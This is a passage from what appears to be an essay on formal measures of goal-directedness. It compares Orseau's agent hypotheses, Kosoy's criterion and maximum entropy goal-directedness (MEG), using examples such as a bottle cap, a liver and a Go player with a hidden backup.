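For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the odds are more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that takes nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon still counts as an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the random path, both families predict badly, but the method still assigns a 92 per cent probability to a device. The method only compares hypotheses that the observer has thought of.

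On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns round and goes to another. Lower scores are better, and the device scores 64.5. The agent hypotheses score 92.1 if they don't allow a change of goal and 30.3 if they do, so the triangle looks like an agent only when a change of goal is allowed.

The choice of hypotheses also raises a problem about computation time. Suppose the observer considers every possible program as a device and gives shorter programs more weight, however long they take to run. One of these programs is a general planner that takes a goal and works out what to do. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by combining the planner with the agent's goal, so the agent hypotheses can outperform the device hypotheses by at most a fixed amount. If the observer instead penalises devices for computation time but doesn't penalise agents for planning time, almost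 everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising complicated goals more heavily.

### Kosoy's criterion

The criterion of Kosoy's that Soto uses in his reply to Filan combines simplicity with a comparison between policies. For a system with a certain policy and a possible goal U, the score is:

score = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well on U) − K(U)

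K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the goal. The first term is optimisation power applied to policies, and the second penalises complicated goals.

Suppose each of ten bowls holds eight fruits, one of them red, and a shopper takes only the red one from each. A random policy would do this with probability 1 in 2³⁰, so the goal of taking red fruit gets 30 bits. If that goal takes 8 bits to specify, its score is 30 − 8 = 22. The goal of taking exactly the ten fruits she took also gets 30 bits, but listing them takes 30 bits, so its score is zero.

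If all sequences of choices are equally likely, however, a contrived goal can still win over a long enough life. The goal "do exactly what this person's brain would do" gains more bits with every choice, while its description stays the same length. Making simpler policies more likely fixes this. A random policy then matches the person's own with a probability of at least about 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of her brain's program. No goal can therefore gain more than about L bits, and a goal that includes a copy of the brain takes about as many bits to describe as it gains.

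The drawback of this remedy is that a system can now get a high score only if its program is much longer than its goal, and a program that tries every plan and picks the best can be very short. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an overview of Kosoy's research programme, raises a similar worry that some very agentic programs may score low on a later measure called ADAM because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple. One way round this is to count running time and memory as part of a program's complexity, as Kosoy does in another version of the criterion, so that a program that tries every plan no longer counts as simple.

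For the Go player, the criterion gives the same wrong result as the rearrangement test. Suppose she has the same 1,024 equally likely plans. The goal of winning again gets 0 bits, because Shin makes every other plan at least as good as hers. The goal of losing gets 10 bits, because no other plan loses as often as hers. If each goal takes 5 bits to specify, winning scores −5 and losing scores +5.

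Kosoy's other version also lets the observer attribute beliefs to the system, as long as they are not too complicated. It gives a system a goal-directed intelligence of at least g bits if, for some goal and some beliefs, every policy that does as well by those beliefs has

complexity of the policy ≥ complexity of the goal + complexity of the beliefs + g

We can now say that the player wants to win and believes that nobody is standing behind her. But we could also say that she wants to lose and believes that the side with less territory wins. Both descriptions predict the same moves, and the second is at most a few bits longer, so a preference for simpler descriptions gives us little reason to choose the first, which is the correct one.

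### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. To avoid assuming that every optimiser is a good one, they consider each level of success that a system could achieve, and predict the most random behaviour that would achieve it. (Hence the name "maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG.) For a single decision, the prediction has the form

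probability of an action ∝ e^(β × expected utility of that action)

When β is zero, all actions are equally likely. A large positive β makes the best action almost certain, and a large negative β makes the worst action almost certain. The observer chooses the β that best predicts what the system actually does, and calculates:

MEG = average log-probability of its choices under that β − average log-probability under random guessing

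Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best β is ln 2, which predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese with a probability of exactly 0.8. The average log-probability is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score zero. A mouse that went away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

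Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged, so MEG doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function. MEG is also zero for any goal that the system can't affect. If the goal is unknown, the observer can search for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

The experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge. The agent starts in one top corner and tries to reach the other, while a wind sometimes blows it one square further up. Making a good policy more random reduced its MEG for the intended goal from 2.4 to almost zero. For the best policies, MEG was 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when any of four squares would do, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. When the researchers searched for the best-predicting goal instead of using the intended one, MEG stayed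 between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares and a narrower goal predicted this better.

The MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes a goal can refer to. If goals can refer to a system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, much like the brick whose goal was to do exactly what it did. The score also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of the grid and receive very different scores.

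### Reading the source code

Filan's objection about source code applies to Yudkowsky's second condition. Once someone could compute a program's behaviour step by step, the program would no longer count as an optimiser, although it had not changed. Dennett considered a similar objection about a Martian super-scientist who can predict people without mentioning beliefs or desires, and to whom we would therefore be like lecterns.

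Yudkowsky accepts this consequence. He calls his second condition epistemic, meaning that it concerns what an observer knows, and says that a powerful enough mind might model human brains like the moving parts of a machine. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises Dennett as holding that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, but that how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is an objective fact. Similarly, whether a suitcase is too heavy to carry is a fact that depends on the strength of the person carrying it.

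This reply is consistent, but it abandons Filan's idea that agency is a mechanical fact, which he still held in a later review of *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. Two engineers examining the same network may disagree about whether it is an optimiser if only one has a computer fast enough to simulate it, even though the network will behave the same way whoever examines it.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because computing a program's behaviour step by step amounts to running it, and Filan wanted a verdict before running it. Someone who has read 4,000 lines of chess code may not know the program's next move, but can still predict from its goal of winning that it will beat a beginner. Having the code therefore makes the goal useless as a predictor only when simulating the program takes little compute.

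A system with a mechanical description may also have one in terms of beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) examines how explaining a system by its internal state relates to describing it as if it were an agent. We can always attribute suitably updating beliefs to a system if we put no limit on its cognition, but not always if its cognition is bounded. Since the unbounded version rules out no system, a description in terms of beliefs and goals must be useful, not merely possible, for the system to count as an optimiser.

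### The cap and the liver

The bottle cap doesn't count as an optimiser on any of these accounts. A rigid object is easy to predict without assuming it has a goal. Since the cap has only one way of behaving, assuming a goal can't make predictions of its behaviour any better than guesses, so its MEG is zero.

The liver is a harder case because, as Filan conceded, someone who knew everything about the body and the economy could predict it exactly from the goal of maximising income. Yudkowsky's second condition is a reasonable answer. Anyone who knew that much could also predict the liver from its chemistry, and the rest of us could not work out how much of a protein it will make by thinking about a bank account, so hardly anyone would find income the most useful way to predict a liver.

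MEG has no such condition, because it compares a goal's predictions only with random guessing. Suppose a liver could work in three ways, two of which would kill its owner, and it always works in the third. The goal of keeping him healthy and the goal of increasing his income both predict this perfectly, so both score ln 3, or about 1.10.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects one thing only through another, its MEG for the nearer thing is at least as high as its MEG for the farther one. This supports the commenter who wanted to call the liver an optimiser for health, but the two scores can be equal. We can separate them by observing livers in different people. If half the livers belong to monks who will have no money whatever happens, treating income as the goal doesn't help us predict what those livers do. The score for income then falls to 0.55, while the score for health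 stays at 1.10. As before, the result for income depends on whose livers we include.

### What the player's moves reveal

The Go player's result is a poor guide to her goal when Shin is behind her, but an observer can also look at her moves. Suppose that at each turn she makes a sensible move with a probability of 0.9 if she is trying to win and 0.1 if she is trying to lose. Four sensible moves in a row favour the first hypothesis by 6,561 to 1. Shin doesn't affect this calculation, because she doesn't know about him and he does nothing. A chip that never activates doesn't affect it either.

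But the observer can decide which moves count as sensible only by working out where different moves would lead. MEG can't be computed from passive observation alone, because it requires trying out other policies in the same surroundings. This is a problem if the surroundings include Shin. Suppose the player can play well, slightly badly or terribly, and Shin notices only terrible play.

| How she plays | Chance of winning without Shin | Chance of winning with Shin |
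|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Slightly badly | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Terribly | 0 | 0.95 |

She always plays well. Without Shin, the goal of winning predicts this perfectly, so her MEG is 1.10. With Shin in the room, someone who knew about him and wanted to win would play terribly, and someone who wanted to lose would play slightly badly. Neither goal predicts good play, and the best β gives her a MEG of 0.02. This low score is better than calling her an optimiser for losing, but it still doesn't reflect that she is trying to win.

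The solution is to calculate the consequences from her point of view. Orseau and colleagues allow for this, because the environment in their agent hypotheses can be the agent's uncertain model of the world instead of the real world. If she thinks there is a one in a million chance that a master is waiting behind her, playing well is clearly her best way to win. As with Soto's remedy for the painting button, the observer then has to attribute beliefs as well as a goal. That is usually easy for a person at a Go board, but the observer may have no idea what an unfamiliar machine believes about its situation.

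So we can tell from the player's actual behaviour that she is trying to win, even though her backup never acts, but we can't tell exactly what she wants. The club player who would hate to be replaced and the mother who needs the prize money would make the same moves as long as neither knew about Shin. To tell them apart, we would have to offer each of them Shin's help and see who gave up her seat.
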